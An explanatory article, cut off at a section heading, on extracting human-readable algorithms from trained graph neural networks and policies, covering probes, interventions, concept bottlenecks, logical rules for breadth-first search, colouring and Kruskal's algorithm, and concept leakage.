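# Extracting readable algorithms from trained neural networks and reinforcement-learning policies

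## What it means to extract an algorithm from a trained network

Algorithm extraction is the attempt to recover the procedure that a trained neural network carries out, in a form that a person can read and rewrite as ordinary code. A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts gradually until the outputs score well on examples. People choose the network's layout and training method, but they do not write the rule that the finished network follows, and they cannot see that rule just by reading a list of thousands or millions of weights.

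For some tasks, such as finding every node reachable from a starting point in a graph, textbooks already contain an exact algorithm, so researchers can compare what they extract with it. Other tasks are hard combinatorial problems, which require finding the best arrangement in a finite but very large set, such as the shortest tour through a hundred cities. For these problems, a trained network may contain a useful rule of thumb that nobody has stated. Explaining such a network well enough for someone to re-implement it is still an open problem.

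### Policies and graph networks

Many of these networks come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by acting. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and collects a numerical reward. Training aims to maximize the total reward. A policy is the function that picks the next action from the current state. It may be deterministic, $\pi(s)=a$, or give each action a probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$. For the tour through a hundred cities, the state could be the map and the part of the tour already chosen, the action could be the next city, and the reward could be the negative of the distance travelled. A table listing the right action for every state would be far too large, so a neural network represents the policy instead.

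When the problem is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them, the usual choice is a graph neural network (GNN). It keeps a short list of numbers for each node, the node's state, and updates that list repeatedly from messages that the neighbours send. Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, write one round of the update as

$$h_i^{(t)} = U\Big(z_i^{(t)},\ \max_{(j,i)\in E} M\big(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

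$z_i^{(t)}$ encodes the current input at node $i$ together with its previous state, and $e_{ij}^{(t)}$ holds the data on an edge, such as its length. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour $j$. The maximum keeps the largest value in each position across those messages, and $U$ combines the result with what node $i$ already holds to give the new state $h_i^{(t)}$. Training sets the weights inside $M$ and $U$. Because every node uses the same two functions in every round, the network can run on a graph of any size.

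Breadth-first search has nearly the same shape. It starts from a source node and marks, in each step, every node that has a marked neighbour:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = 1 \ \text{ if } x_i^{(t)}=1 \text{ or some neighbour } j \text{ has } x_j^{(t)}=1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $M$ returns the neighbour's bit, the maximum of the messages is 1 exactly when some neighbour has a mark. One round of message passing can also carry out one step of the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. That step replaces a node's distance with the smaller of its present value and $\min_j (x_j + e_{ji})$, taken over its neighbours $j$. A message function that returns $-(x_j + e_{ji})$ turns this minimum into a maximum.

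Veličković and colleagues tested how much taking the maximum matters. They trained networks on graphs of 20 nodes to imitate both algorithms at once, then ran them on graphs of 100 nodes. Averaged over all steps, the network with the maximum correctly predicted which nodes the search had reached 99.92% of the time, against 27.17% for a network that averaged its messages. It correctly predicted the previous node on the shortest path 90.91% of the time, against 44.24%. Part of the first gap comes from learning two tasks together, since all the graph networks they tried could learn the breadth-first rule by itself. The resemblance between the two updates shows only that this kind of network can easily represent the algorithm, not that a particular trained network does.

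### Training on the steps of an algorithm

Training networks to execute known algorithms is called neural algorithmic reasoning. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Veličković and Blundell (2021) argue for it on the grounds that algorithms have guarantees that networks lack. A sorting algorithm, for example, is guaranteed to work on every list of any length, while a network that sorts test lists well may fail on other lists. A network might gain some of that reliability by imitating the algorithm's outputs or, in the strongest case, its intermediate steps as well.

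To imitate the steps, researchers run the textbook algorithm on generated inputs and record its state after each step. These records are the hints. An encoder turns the input and the current hints into node states, a GNN performs one round of message passing, and a decoder reads the next hints off the result. The training loss, the quantity that training drives down, adds the errors on the final answer and on every intermediate state:

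$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}.$$

At test time, the network continues from its own predictions. According to *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), such networks now cover sorting, searching, dynamic programming, and algorithms on graphs, strings and geometric figures.

This training doesn't determine how the network reaches its answer. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the official baseline from CLRS, a standard benchmark for these tasks, on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. The error on the final answer fell quickly, while the error on the hints barely moved. They then applied the final decoder to the network's intermediate states. After four steps, the states for 32 of 64 lists decoded to a sorted list, whereas insertion sort itself finished none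 of those lists before step 14. The network had learned a faster way to sort, even though the loss function penalised it for departing from the steps of insertion sort.

### Four forms of extracted procedure

An extracted procedure is any rule, formula, circuit or program offered as an account of what the network does. A small example shows how these forms differ. The example network only decides whether a node has a visited neighbour, a property that *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) uses when extracting rules for breadth-first search from a graph network. In the example network, each neighbour sends a bit, 1 for visited and 0 for unvisited. One internal unit, $a$, holds the maximum of the incoming bits, and another, $b$, holds their sum. The output is 1 when $a$ exceeds 0.5, and the weight from $b$ to the output is zero.

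A logical formula describes the output in terms of concepts, properties that a person can name:

$$\text{output}(i) \iff \exists j\,\big(\text{edge}(j,i) \wedge \text{visited}(j)\big).$$

In words, the output is 1 if and only if some visited node $j$ has an edge to $i$. How much such a formula explains depends on its vocabulary, the list of concepts it may use. If that list already includes "has a visited neighbour", the formula shrinks to that one concept and no longer shows how a visited neighbour is found.

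A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to produce the behaviour. In this example, it runs from the incoming bits through unit $a$ to the threshold at 0.5, and excludes unit $b$. Unlike the formula, a circuit shows where the computation happens, but someone still has to work out what the units mean.

A program gives the steps in a form that a computer can run:

```python
def has_visited_neighbour(i, neighbours, visited):
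    for j in neighbours[i]:
        if visited[j]:
            return True
    return False
```

This code returns the right answer for every graph. But it checks the neighbours one at a time, in an order the programmer chose, and stops at the first success, while the network processes all the bits together.

The last form is a verbal description of the strategy, such as "the network checks whether the search has already reached a place next to this one." This is the easiest form to understand but the least precise. For example, it doesn't specify whether a visited node counts as its own neighbour, which the formula and the program determine from the list of edges. In the experiments of Veličković and colleagues it did count, because they gave every node an edge to itself.

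A researcher can also fit a decision tree, formula or program to the network's choices, which gives a readable procedure without examining the network's internals. This method, called distillation, is common for policies. Of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that fit a readable stand-in to an opaque policy, 17 use decision trees, which are nested series of yes-or-no questions, and five use programs.

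### Probes and interventions

Researchers can look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the network's activations (the values its internal units take on a given input). They run the network on many inputs, label each input for the concept (such as "has two visited neighbours"), train the classifier on the stored activations and test it on new inputs. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). One limitation, according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that probes are mainly useful to people who already have an idea of which properties might matter.

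A more serious problem is that a network can contain information it doesn't use. In the small example, a probe would read the number of visited neighbours from unit $b$ without error, even though $b$ has no effect on anything. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show this with a network that adds three digits. One unit holds the sum of the first two digits and another holds the third digit, which are the quantities a person would use to work out the total. But the output comes from a further unit that adds all three digits directly, so neither of the other two units affects it.

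In an intervention, researchers change an activation or a weight and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. The simplest kind, ablation, replaces a unit's value with a neutral reference value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) derives two scores from ablation. Necessity is the share of the network's performance that disappears when researchers ablate the chosen units, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else.

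Geiger and colleagues use a more exact kind of intervention, the interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose our account of an adding network is that it first computes $x+y$ at some location and then adds $z$. We run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and copy the value at that location from the second run into the first. If the account is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the visited-neighbour network, we can copy values from a node with three visited neighbours into the run for a node with none. Copying $a$ changes the output from 0 to 1, but copying $b$ leaves it at 0.

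### Three tests of an account

The easiest test is to measure agreement, the share of unseen inputs on which the extracted procedure gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, calls this fidelity and distinguishes it from accuracy. Similar accuracy does not guarantee high agreement. On a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the extracted tree on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. On heart-disease data, they agreed on 94.1%. For graph networks, it matters a lot whether the unseen inputs include graphs larger than those in training, because a shortcut is more likely to fail on them.

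A network and a proposed algorithm can agree on every input and still compute the output differently. If the small network were changed to ignore $a$ and depend only on whether $b$ exceeds 0.5, its outputs would stay the same on every possible graph, but its circuit would be different. Interventions can distinguish the two circuits. Researchers score the match between network and algorithm by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which both still give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) includes a tiny logical network that is correct on all four possible inputs but scores only 81.25%, because six of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each of two intermediate variables) give a different output from the one the algorithm predicts. The score is evidence about faithfulness, the degree to which an account describes the computation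 itself and not only its outputs, though more than one account may fit the same set of swaps.

Re-implementation is the most demanding test. Someone who has only the account writes ordinary code from it, and the code's outputs are then compared with the network's on the same inputs. Barez and colleagues propose a less demanding test, which measures how much better people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. People can use common sense to fill gaps in an explanation, but code has to return something for every input, including ties and rare positions, and has to determine when to stop, so re-implementation exposes the gaps quickly.

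Distilled procedures are an exception to this ranking. A distilled tree is already code, so it passes the third test by construction, but it may be unrelated to how the network works. For these procedures, the degree of agreement with the network matters most, and any claim about the network's internals also needs evidence from interventions.

### From rule extraction to circuits

People have been trying to extract rules from neural networks for more than thirty years. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built a network from rules experts had written, trained it on examples and read the corrected rules back from the weights. They assumed that every unit is either fully on or fully off. Each unit then acts as a yes-or-no rule, and the task is to find which combinations of inputs push its weighted sum over its threshold. Listing all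 the combinations takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they grouped inputs of similar weight and wrote rules of the form "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold". They also assumed that training leaves the meaning of the units mostly intact, which let them reuse the experts' names. The many small weights they dropped could add up, so they warned that the extracted rules may miss some cases and wrongly include others.

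Craven and Shavlik instead ignored the weights. Their program, TREPAN, had the network classify artificial inputs wherever more data would help, then built a decision tree of at most 15 questions from the results. Other researchers turned recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. By 1995 there were enough extraction methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

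Another approach builds the readable part in before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea in which one part of the network, $g$, predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and a second part, $f$, computes the answer from those concepts alone, so that the output is $f(g(x))$. They used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, for knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for photographs of 200 bird species. The best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on the birds, naming the wrong species in 19.9% of cases against 17.5%, and slightly more accurate on the x-rays. A user can also overwrite a concept that the model got wrong, which can change the answer, and such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

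The concept units in such a layer can carry more information about the task than the concepts they stand for, which *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and earlier work call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless, meaning that the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. Leakage remains a problem for extraction, because a formula written over the concept names leaves out whatever else the units carry.

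The most recent work again examines the weights, now in networks that nobody designed to be readable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define this field, mechanistic interpretability, as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Barez and colleagues trace the field from the automata of the 1990s, through a 2020 programme that looked for circuits in image networks, to later work on small models that do modular arithmetic. Full translations are rare. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most studies address only part of the goal, such as finding the units that respond to one feature or the circuit behind one behaviour.

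## Breadth-first search, graph colouring and Kruskal's algorithm as logical rules

Georgiev and colleagues trained a graph neural network on the steps of textbook algorithms and made it compute its outputs from a layer of named concepts, which they say nobody had done in such a network before. They then extracted logical formulas from that layer. This is the founding result for reading a graph network as a set of rules. They released it in 2021 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2022.

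### The three algorithms

Breadth-first search repeats the marking step described earlier until no unmarked node has a marked neighbour.

Graph colouring means giving each node a colour so that no two neighbours share one. The algorithm used here is a parallel heuristic that Jones and Plassmann published in 1993. Each node starts with a random whole number as its priority, and neighbours always have different priorities. In each step, an uncoloured node is coloured if its priority is higher than that of every uncoloured neighbour. It takes the first colour, in a fixed order, that none of its neighbours has. Many nodes can do this at the same time. Georgiev and colleagues allowed five colours and gave every node exactly five neighbours, which makes the task hard but seldom impossible.

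Kruskal's algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes of a graph with the smallest total weight. It goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one unless it would close a loop with edges already kept. To check this, it groups the nodes into sets. Each node starts in its own set, and keeping an edge merges the sets at its two ends. The algorithm rejects an edge if both ends are already in the same set.

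For each algorithm, Georgiev and colleagues wrote down a short list of concepts:

| Algorithm | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | has been visited; has visited neighbours |
| Parallel colouring | is coloured; has priority; colour 1 seen, ..., colour 5 seen |
| Kruskal | lighter edges visited; nodes in same set; edge in tree |

They chose these based on which properties of a node and its surroundings the algorithm uses, but did not tell the network how to combine them.

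### A graph network with a concept layer

The network has four parts that work in sequence for each step $t$ of the algorithm:

$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big), \quad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E\big), \quad c_i^{(t)} = \sigma\big(g'(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)})\big), \quad y_i^{(t)} = g\big(c_i^{(t)}\big).$$

The encoder $f$ and the GNN processor $P$ work as in the networks described earlier, producing the new hidden states $H$ from the node inputs $x_i$, the previous hidden states and the edges $E$. The concept decoder $g'$ turns each hidden state into one number per concept, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The output decoder $g$ computes each node's answer using only those values.

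A separate termination network determines whether to run another step. It first passes the new outputs through the encoder and processor again to preview the state that the next step would start from. Georgiev and colleagues found that averaging the nodes' hidden states was not good enough, because a single node can be the reason to continue and an average would obscure it. They instead adapted PrediNet, an existing design that can represent several simple statements joined by "and". The termination network uses the hidden states directly, bypassing the concepts.

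Training minimises the sum of the errors on the concepts, the outputs and the decision to continue. The labels for all three come from running the textbook algorithm, and each training step starts from that algorithm's state rather than from the network's own previous output. Kruskal's algorithm takes one step per edge, so its network has no termination part.

### From concept values to formulas

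To get a formula, Georgiev and colleagues round each concept value to true or false and treat the output decoder as a truth table. For breadth-first search, the table has four rows:

| Has been visited | Has visited neighbours | Visited after this step |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | never occurs |

Each row that leads to "yes" becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and "or" joins the rows. Logicians call this shape disjunctive normal form. With $V$ for "has been visited" and $N$ for "has visited neighbours", it gives

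$$\text{visited}(n) \iff \big(\neg V(n) \wedge N(n)\big) \vee \big(V(n) \wedge N(n)\big).$$

The value of $V$ makes no difference here, so standard simplification methods shorten the right-hand side to $N(n)$. All five training runs produced this formula, as well as $\neg V(n) \wedge \neg N(n)$ for "not visited", where $\neg V(n)$ is redundant but harmless.

The software that builds the formulas takes as input the output decoder's weights, the predicted concepts on the training data, and the correct labels for that data. It uses the weights to select which concepts matter. Because it also uses the correct labels, the formulas partly reflect those labels and don't describe only the network.

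Colouring is harder because seven concepts allow 128 combinations, and many of them never occur in training. Formulas then pick up conditions that happen to fit. In one run, the formula for an uncoloured node mentioned colour 5 for no good reason. Georgiev and colleagues dealt with this by adding an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the decoder's weights, to the training loss. The penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. After 2,000 of the 3,000 passes through the training data, they also deleted every concept $j$ whose weights were small in total:

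$$\text{keep concept } j \text{ only if } \lVert W_j \rVert_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_i \lVert W_i \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\lVert W_j \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights leading out of concept $j$. With this pruning, the formula for an uncoloured node came out as "not coloured and without priority" in all five runs. The rule for colour 2 became

$$(\text{coloured} \wedge \neg\text{priority} \wedge \text{seen}_1 \wedge \neg\text{seen}_2) \vee (\neg\text{coloured} \wedge \text{priority} \wedge \text{seen}_1 \wedge \neg\text{seen}_2).$$

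No concept stores a node's own colour, so each step recomputes it from the formula. This is safe because no neighbour of a node with colour 2 can later take colour 2, and the neighbour with colour 1 keeps its colour. But the rule works only if a node's own colour does not count as "seen", which someone writing code from the formula would have to work out. Otherwise, a node with colour 2 would stop satisfying the rule for colour 2 in the next step.

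In four of the five runs, all the colouring formulas were right. In the other run, the rule for colour 2 had an extra clause that applies to a node with priority that has seen colour 4 but not colours 2 or 3. The clause doesn't check for colour 1, so if the neighbours have only colour 4, the node would satisfy the rules for both colours 1 and 2. Such differences barely affect accuracy. On graphs of 100 nodes, the cluttered formulas from training without the penalty and pruning got 98.93% of final colours right, compared with 99.08% for the clean ones.

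### Finding the stopping rule by enumeration

The stopping rule concerns the whole graph, and no single node's concepts determine it. Georgiev and colleagues assumed that it has the form "continue as long as some node matches a certain pattern". For each recorded step $j$ in the training data, they collected the set $U_j$ of concept combinations that occur among the nodes after the step. They then searched for a pattern such that, for every $j$,

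$$\text{continue}_j \iff \text{some combination in } U_j \text{ matches the pattern}.$$

A pattern can require a concept to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. With $k$ concepts there are $3^k - 1$ patterns, excluding the one that ignores them all. That is 8 patterns for breadth-first search and 2,186 for colouring. The search tries them all and gives priority to those with fewer concepts. It returned "some node is unvisited and has a visited neighbour" for breadth-first search and "some node is not coloured" for colouring.

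The result depends on the training graphs. The rule "some node is unvisited" is shorter and is correct on any connected graph, but it fails here because the training set includes disconnected graphs, on which the search never reaches some nodes. If all the training graphs had been connected, the enumeration would have returned the shorter rule, and code written from it would run forever on a disconnected graph.

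The enumeration also does not involve the termination network. The labels for "continue" come from the textbook algorithm, so the resulting rule restates the textbook's stopping condition in the chosen vocabulary. The procedure does not test whether the network uses the same condition.

### Running the breadth-first rule by hand

Suppose a breadth-first search starts at A in a graph with five nodes, A to E, and edges A–B, A–C, B–D and D–E. The rule marks a node as visited if and only if it has a visited neighbour. Georgiev and colleagues gave every node in the breadth-first and colouring graphs an edge to itself, so a visited node is always its own visited neighbour. Without these edges, the rule would unmark A in the first step, because neither B nor C has been visited yet.

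| Step | Visited before | Have a visited neighbour | Visited after | Reason to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B, C | A, B, C | D is next to B |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | E is next to D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | none, so stop |

Without the self-loops, the same formula fails at the first step, which would mark B and C but unmark A. The second step would mark A and D and unmark B and C. From the third step on, the marked nodes would alternate between {B, C, E} and {A, D}. The stopping rule would never apply, because some unvisited node would always have a visited neighbour. To write a working program, a person who has only the formula needs to know about the self-loops or change the condition to "has been visited or has visited neighbours".

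### Accepting and rejecting edges with the Kruskal rule

In four of five runs, the formula for keeping an edge $e$ in the tree was

$$\big(\text{lighter}(e) \wedge \text{same}(e) \wedge \text{in}(e)\big) \vee \big(\text{lighter}(e) \wedge \neg\text{same}(e) \wedge \neg\text{in}(e)\big).$$

Here $\text{lighter}$ means that the algorithm has already visited all lighter edges, $\text{same}$ means that both ends of the edge are in the same set, and $\text{in}$ means that the edge is already in the tree. The example graph has edges P–Q (weight 1), Q–R (weight 2), P–R (weight 3) and R–S (weight 4).

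After the algorithm has accepted P–Q, it considers Q–R. The only lighter edge is P–Q, so $\text{lighter}$ is true. Q is in the set {P, Q} and R is alone, so $\text{same}$ is false. The edge is not yet in the tree. The part of the formula after "or" is therefore true, and the algorithm accepts Q–R. In later steps all three concepts are true for this edge, so the part before "or" is true and the edge stays in the tree.

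Next comes P–R. Its lighter edges are done, but P and R are now both in {P, Q, R}. With $\text{lighter}$ and $\text{same}$ true and $\text{in}$ false, neither part of the formula holds, so P–R stays out. The extracted formula for rejection,

$$\big(\text{same}(e) \wedge \neg\text{in}(e)\big) \vee \big(\neg\text{lighter}(e) \wedge \neg\text{in}(e)\big),$$

is true for P–R because of its first half. At this moment it is also true for R–S, because of its second half, since the algorithm hasn't yet visited P–R when it considers that edge.

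These two formulas cover only five of the eight combinations. The other three, such as an edge that is in the tree although its ends are in different sets, cannot occur if the concepts are correct. But a network sometimes predicts concepts wrongly, and if this produces one of those three combinations, neither formula applies. In the remaining run, the formula for keeping an edge was $(\text{lighter} \wedge \text{in}) \vee (\text{lighter} \wedge \neg\text{same})$, which keeps an edge in that example case. Both versions are exact on correct concepts, so the training data did not determine which one was learned.

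### Accuracy on graphs up to 100 nodes

Georgiev and colleagues trained on graphs of 20 nodes for breadth-first search and colouring. For Kruskal's algorithm, they ran short of memory and trained on graphs of 8 nodes. They tested all three on graphs of up to 100 nodes. To score a formula, they applied it to the concepts the network predicted and compared the result with the correct answer. These are the accuracies on the final outputs at 100 nodes, averaged over five runs:

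| Algorithm | Ordinary network | Network with concept layer | Formula | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parallel colouring | 99.13% | 99.10% | 99.08% | 99.42% |
| Kruskal | 86.69% | 91.29% | 91.15% | 97.09% |

The concept layer did not hurt performance, and it improved performance on Kruskal's algorithm. It also reduced the variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.86 percentage points against 4.28 for the ordinary network. This may be because the concept labels give the network more correct answers to learn from. In graph colouring, the network with the concept layer also predicted when to stop more accurately (98.59% against 95.08%).

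All the scores compare outputs with the right answer, so they give only a lower bound on how often the formula and the network agree. In colouring, the network is wrong on 0.90% of nodes and the formula on 0.92%, so they agree on at least 98.18%. The same calculation for Kruskal's algorithm gives a minimum of only 82.44%. The real figure is probably much higher, because the formula and the output decoder start from the same predicted concepts.

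An accuracy of 91% per edge can also leave many errors in a single graph. A ladder-shaped graph with 100 nodes, one of the kinds in the test set, has 148 edges, so an error rate of 8.7% would mean about 13 wrong edges. Even one wrong edge makes the spanning tree incorrect. The formula is exact when the concepts are correct, so its errors must come from wrongly predicted concepts.

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that scores per node and scores per graph can differ widely. The Pointer Graph Network, an earlier type of network, was trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on breadth-first search in graphs of 1,600 nodes. It got 98.5% of nodes right, but it got every node right in 0.0% of the graphs.

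### The parts of the algorithms that the concepts hide

Someone with only the extracted rules can re-implement breadth-first search. They can compute "has visited neighbours" with a short loop, and the stopping rule introduces no other new terms. But the vocabulary used to write the rules already contained nearly all of the explanation before training began.

For Kruskal's algorithm, the formula is not enough. A complete program looks like this:

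```python
def kruskal(nodes, edges):            # edges: (weight, a, b)
    group = {n: n for n in nodes}
    tree = []
    for weight, a, b in sorted(edges):
        if group[a] != group[b]:
            tree.append((a, b))
            old, new = group[b], group[a]
            for n in nodes:
                if group[n] == old:
                    group[n] = new
    return tree
```

The formula provides the test in the `if` line and the decision to keep the edge. It doesn't contain the sorting, the table of groups or the loop that merges two groups, which make up most of the algorithm. The concepts "lighter edges visited" and "nodes in same set" stand in for these steps, and a programmer who has never seen Kruskal's algorithm would have to invent them.

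Georgiev and colleagues designed large components of the network for these jobs. One takes the edge weights in binary and points to the lightest unvisited edge. The other is a Pointer Graph Network that records the sets by having nodes point to one another. It predicts whether two nodes are in the same set and which pointers to change after two sets merge. They trained both components on the correct intermediate results. So people supplied both the concepts and the division of the algorithm into subtasks, and no formula describes how the trained components find the lightest edge or merge the sets.

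The colouring rules have a smaller gap of the same kind. "Has priority" requires a node to compare its number with those of its uncoloured neighbours, and the rules do not describe this comparison. "Has priority" was also one of the hardest concepts for the network to learn. When its accuracy dropped during training, the accuracy of almost every other concept dropped too, because colouring nodes in the wrong order changes the colour information their neighbours receive. When Georgiev and colleagues trained a network that always received the correct value of "has priority", it learned the other concepts almost perfectly.

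The readable form did help to reveal a redundant concept. A decision tree fitted to the correct concepts and outputs for colouring never used "colour 5 seen". The concept is unnecessary because once a node has seen the first four colours, only the fifth is left.

They left out shortest-path algorithms because those need sums and minima, which formulas over true-or-false concepts cannot express. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoid this limit by keeping numbers apart from logic. In their network, each node and edge is always in one of a few discrete states, and each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. Numbers such as edge weights only help to select that neighbour, and the states determine whether the network keeps, moves, adds or increments them. Because the states are finite, the researchers could compare every possible transition in their trained networks with the textbook algorithm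 and guarantee correct execution on graphs of any size. On six algorithms, including Dijkstra's and Prim's (another method for minimum spanning trees), the networks got every node right on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

### Concept leakage

The formulas also rest on the assumption that a concept unit carries only its concept. The unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, while the formula uses only whether that number counts as true. Suppose a breadth-first network gives "has visited neighbours" the value 0.9 for nodes near the source and 0.6 for nodes further away. Both count as true, but the output decoder receives the exact numbers and could treat the two kinds of node differently, which the formula would not show.

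This is an example of concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it for each concept as

$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\ I(y;\hat{c}_i) - I(y;c_i)\big)}{H(y)}.$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$, and $I$ is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. The score compares the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ with the true concept $c_i$ and is zero if the prediction contains no more information about the answer than the true concept does.

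An early experiment shows how easily leakage arises. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always false and correct concept labels would have allowed only 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The network reached 69%. They had also trained the concept part first and then frozen it, so training on the odd-or-even task couldn't have taught it to encode the answer. The network could still use small differences in the concept values, because a digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher value for "is a 4" than one that doesn't.

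The best recent evidence comes from *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026). One of its image datasets has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts chose the right class only about 12% of the time. Models that rounded their predicted concepts to true or false (hard concepts) reached 9–10%, while models that kept the exact numbers (soft concepts) reached 71–75%. All of these models predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy. Most of the soft models' success therefore came from information that the concept names do not describe, and this could not be seen from their concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues found the same problem when they compared two soft models that both predicted concepts and answers perfectly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67.4 percentage points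 below the accuracy that the true concepts allow.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests directly for leakage by retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. LF-CBM, an earlier model whose output layer takes continuous concept values as input, leaked strongly in these experiments.

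Georgiev and colleagues' network also has soft concepts, and they trained its concepts and outputs together, which is known to encourage leakage. If its output decoder relied heavily on the exact concept values, rounding them should reduce accuracy a lot, as it does in *CBM-Bench*. But the formula, which uses only rounded values, loses just 0.14 percentage points on Kruskal's algorithm and 0.02 on colouring. There is also less reason for leakage here, because the true concepts fully determine the output. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that a task needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model.

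This is only a partial reply, because rounded concepts can leak as well. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the concept values that a standard bottleneck model produced for the bird photographs Koh and colleagues had used. The classifiers identified the right species 69.0% of the time with exact values and 68.5% with rounded ones. Classifiers given human annotations of each photograph reached only about 37%, which suggests leakage that the small gap between exact and rounded values doesn't reveal. The annotations are noisy, so 37% is not a strict ceiling on accuracy without leakage. Much of the difference between 37% and 69% arises because the training labels are identical for all photographs of a species. A network can recognise the species from any cue and then predict the concepts that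 usually go with it, including ones that the photograph doesn't show.

That route is unavailable in the graph experiments, where the labels are exact for every node and step. In graph colouring, the rounded concepts match the true ones 99.4% of the time, so they can carry little other information. They could carry more in Kruskal's algorithm, where the match is 97.1%.

In all three tasks, the hidden state passes from one step to the next without going through the concepts, so the network can carry forward information that is missing from the formulas. In breadth-first search and colouring, the termination network also takes the hidden state directly as input. Changing a concept inside a trained network and checking whether the output follows the formula would test the output decoder, but testing the rest would require interventions on the hidden state. Georgiev and colleagues report neither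 experiment.

### The cost of choosing concepts by hand

To apply this method, someone must know which properties matter, label them for every node in every step, and keep the list short enough for the enumeration to finish. This is easy for a textbook algorithm, because a program can produce the labels, but not for most other tasks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that labels are expensive to collect and that it is hard to say in advance which concepts a task will need. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model without leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3%. The paper counts such leakage as harmless, but it matters for extracting the procedure, because a formula over the 22 concepts would leave out whatever accounts for the additional 26 points.

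*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (2026) adds a concept layer to networks that classify whole graphs, but it still needs a predefined list of concepts, each describing a small subgraph. Other methods let the network form its own concepts and then try to name them.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's method doesn't need named concepts, but it trains networks on the intermediate steps of the textbook algorithm. They also tried training networks for breadth-first search on the final answers alone, but none became perfect even on the validation data. In the best networks, the states mostly recorded a node's distance from the source. A network with $k$ states could record distances up to $k$, and beyond that its updates no longer followed the search.

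## Logical rules from graph classifiers when nobody supplies the concepts

Researchers often train graph networks to predict a property of a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. No textbook algorithm computes whether a compound causes mutations, so a method that extracts rules from such a network has to find the concepts for those rules in the network's internal states or in the graphs.

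Most of the methods below use the same few datasets. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. BBBP contains about 2,050 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, and NCI1 contains 4,110 labelled by anticancer activity. BAMultiShapes is artificial, so its correct rule is known: a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of three shapes (a house, a wheel and a grid).

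### How LogicXGNN builds a rule

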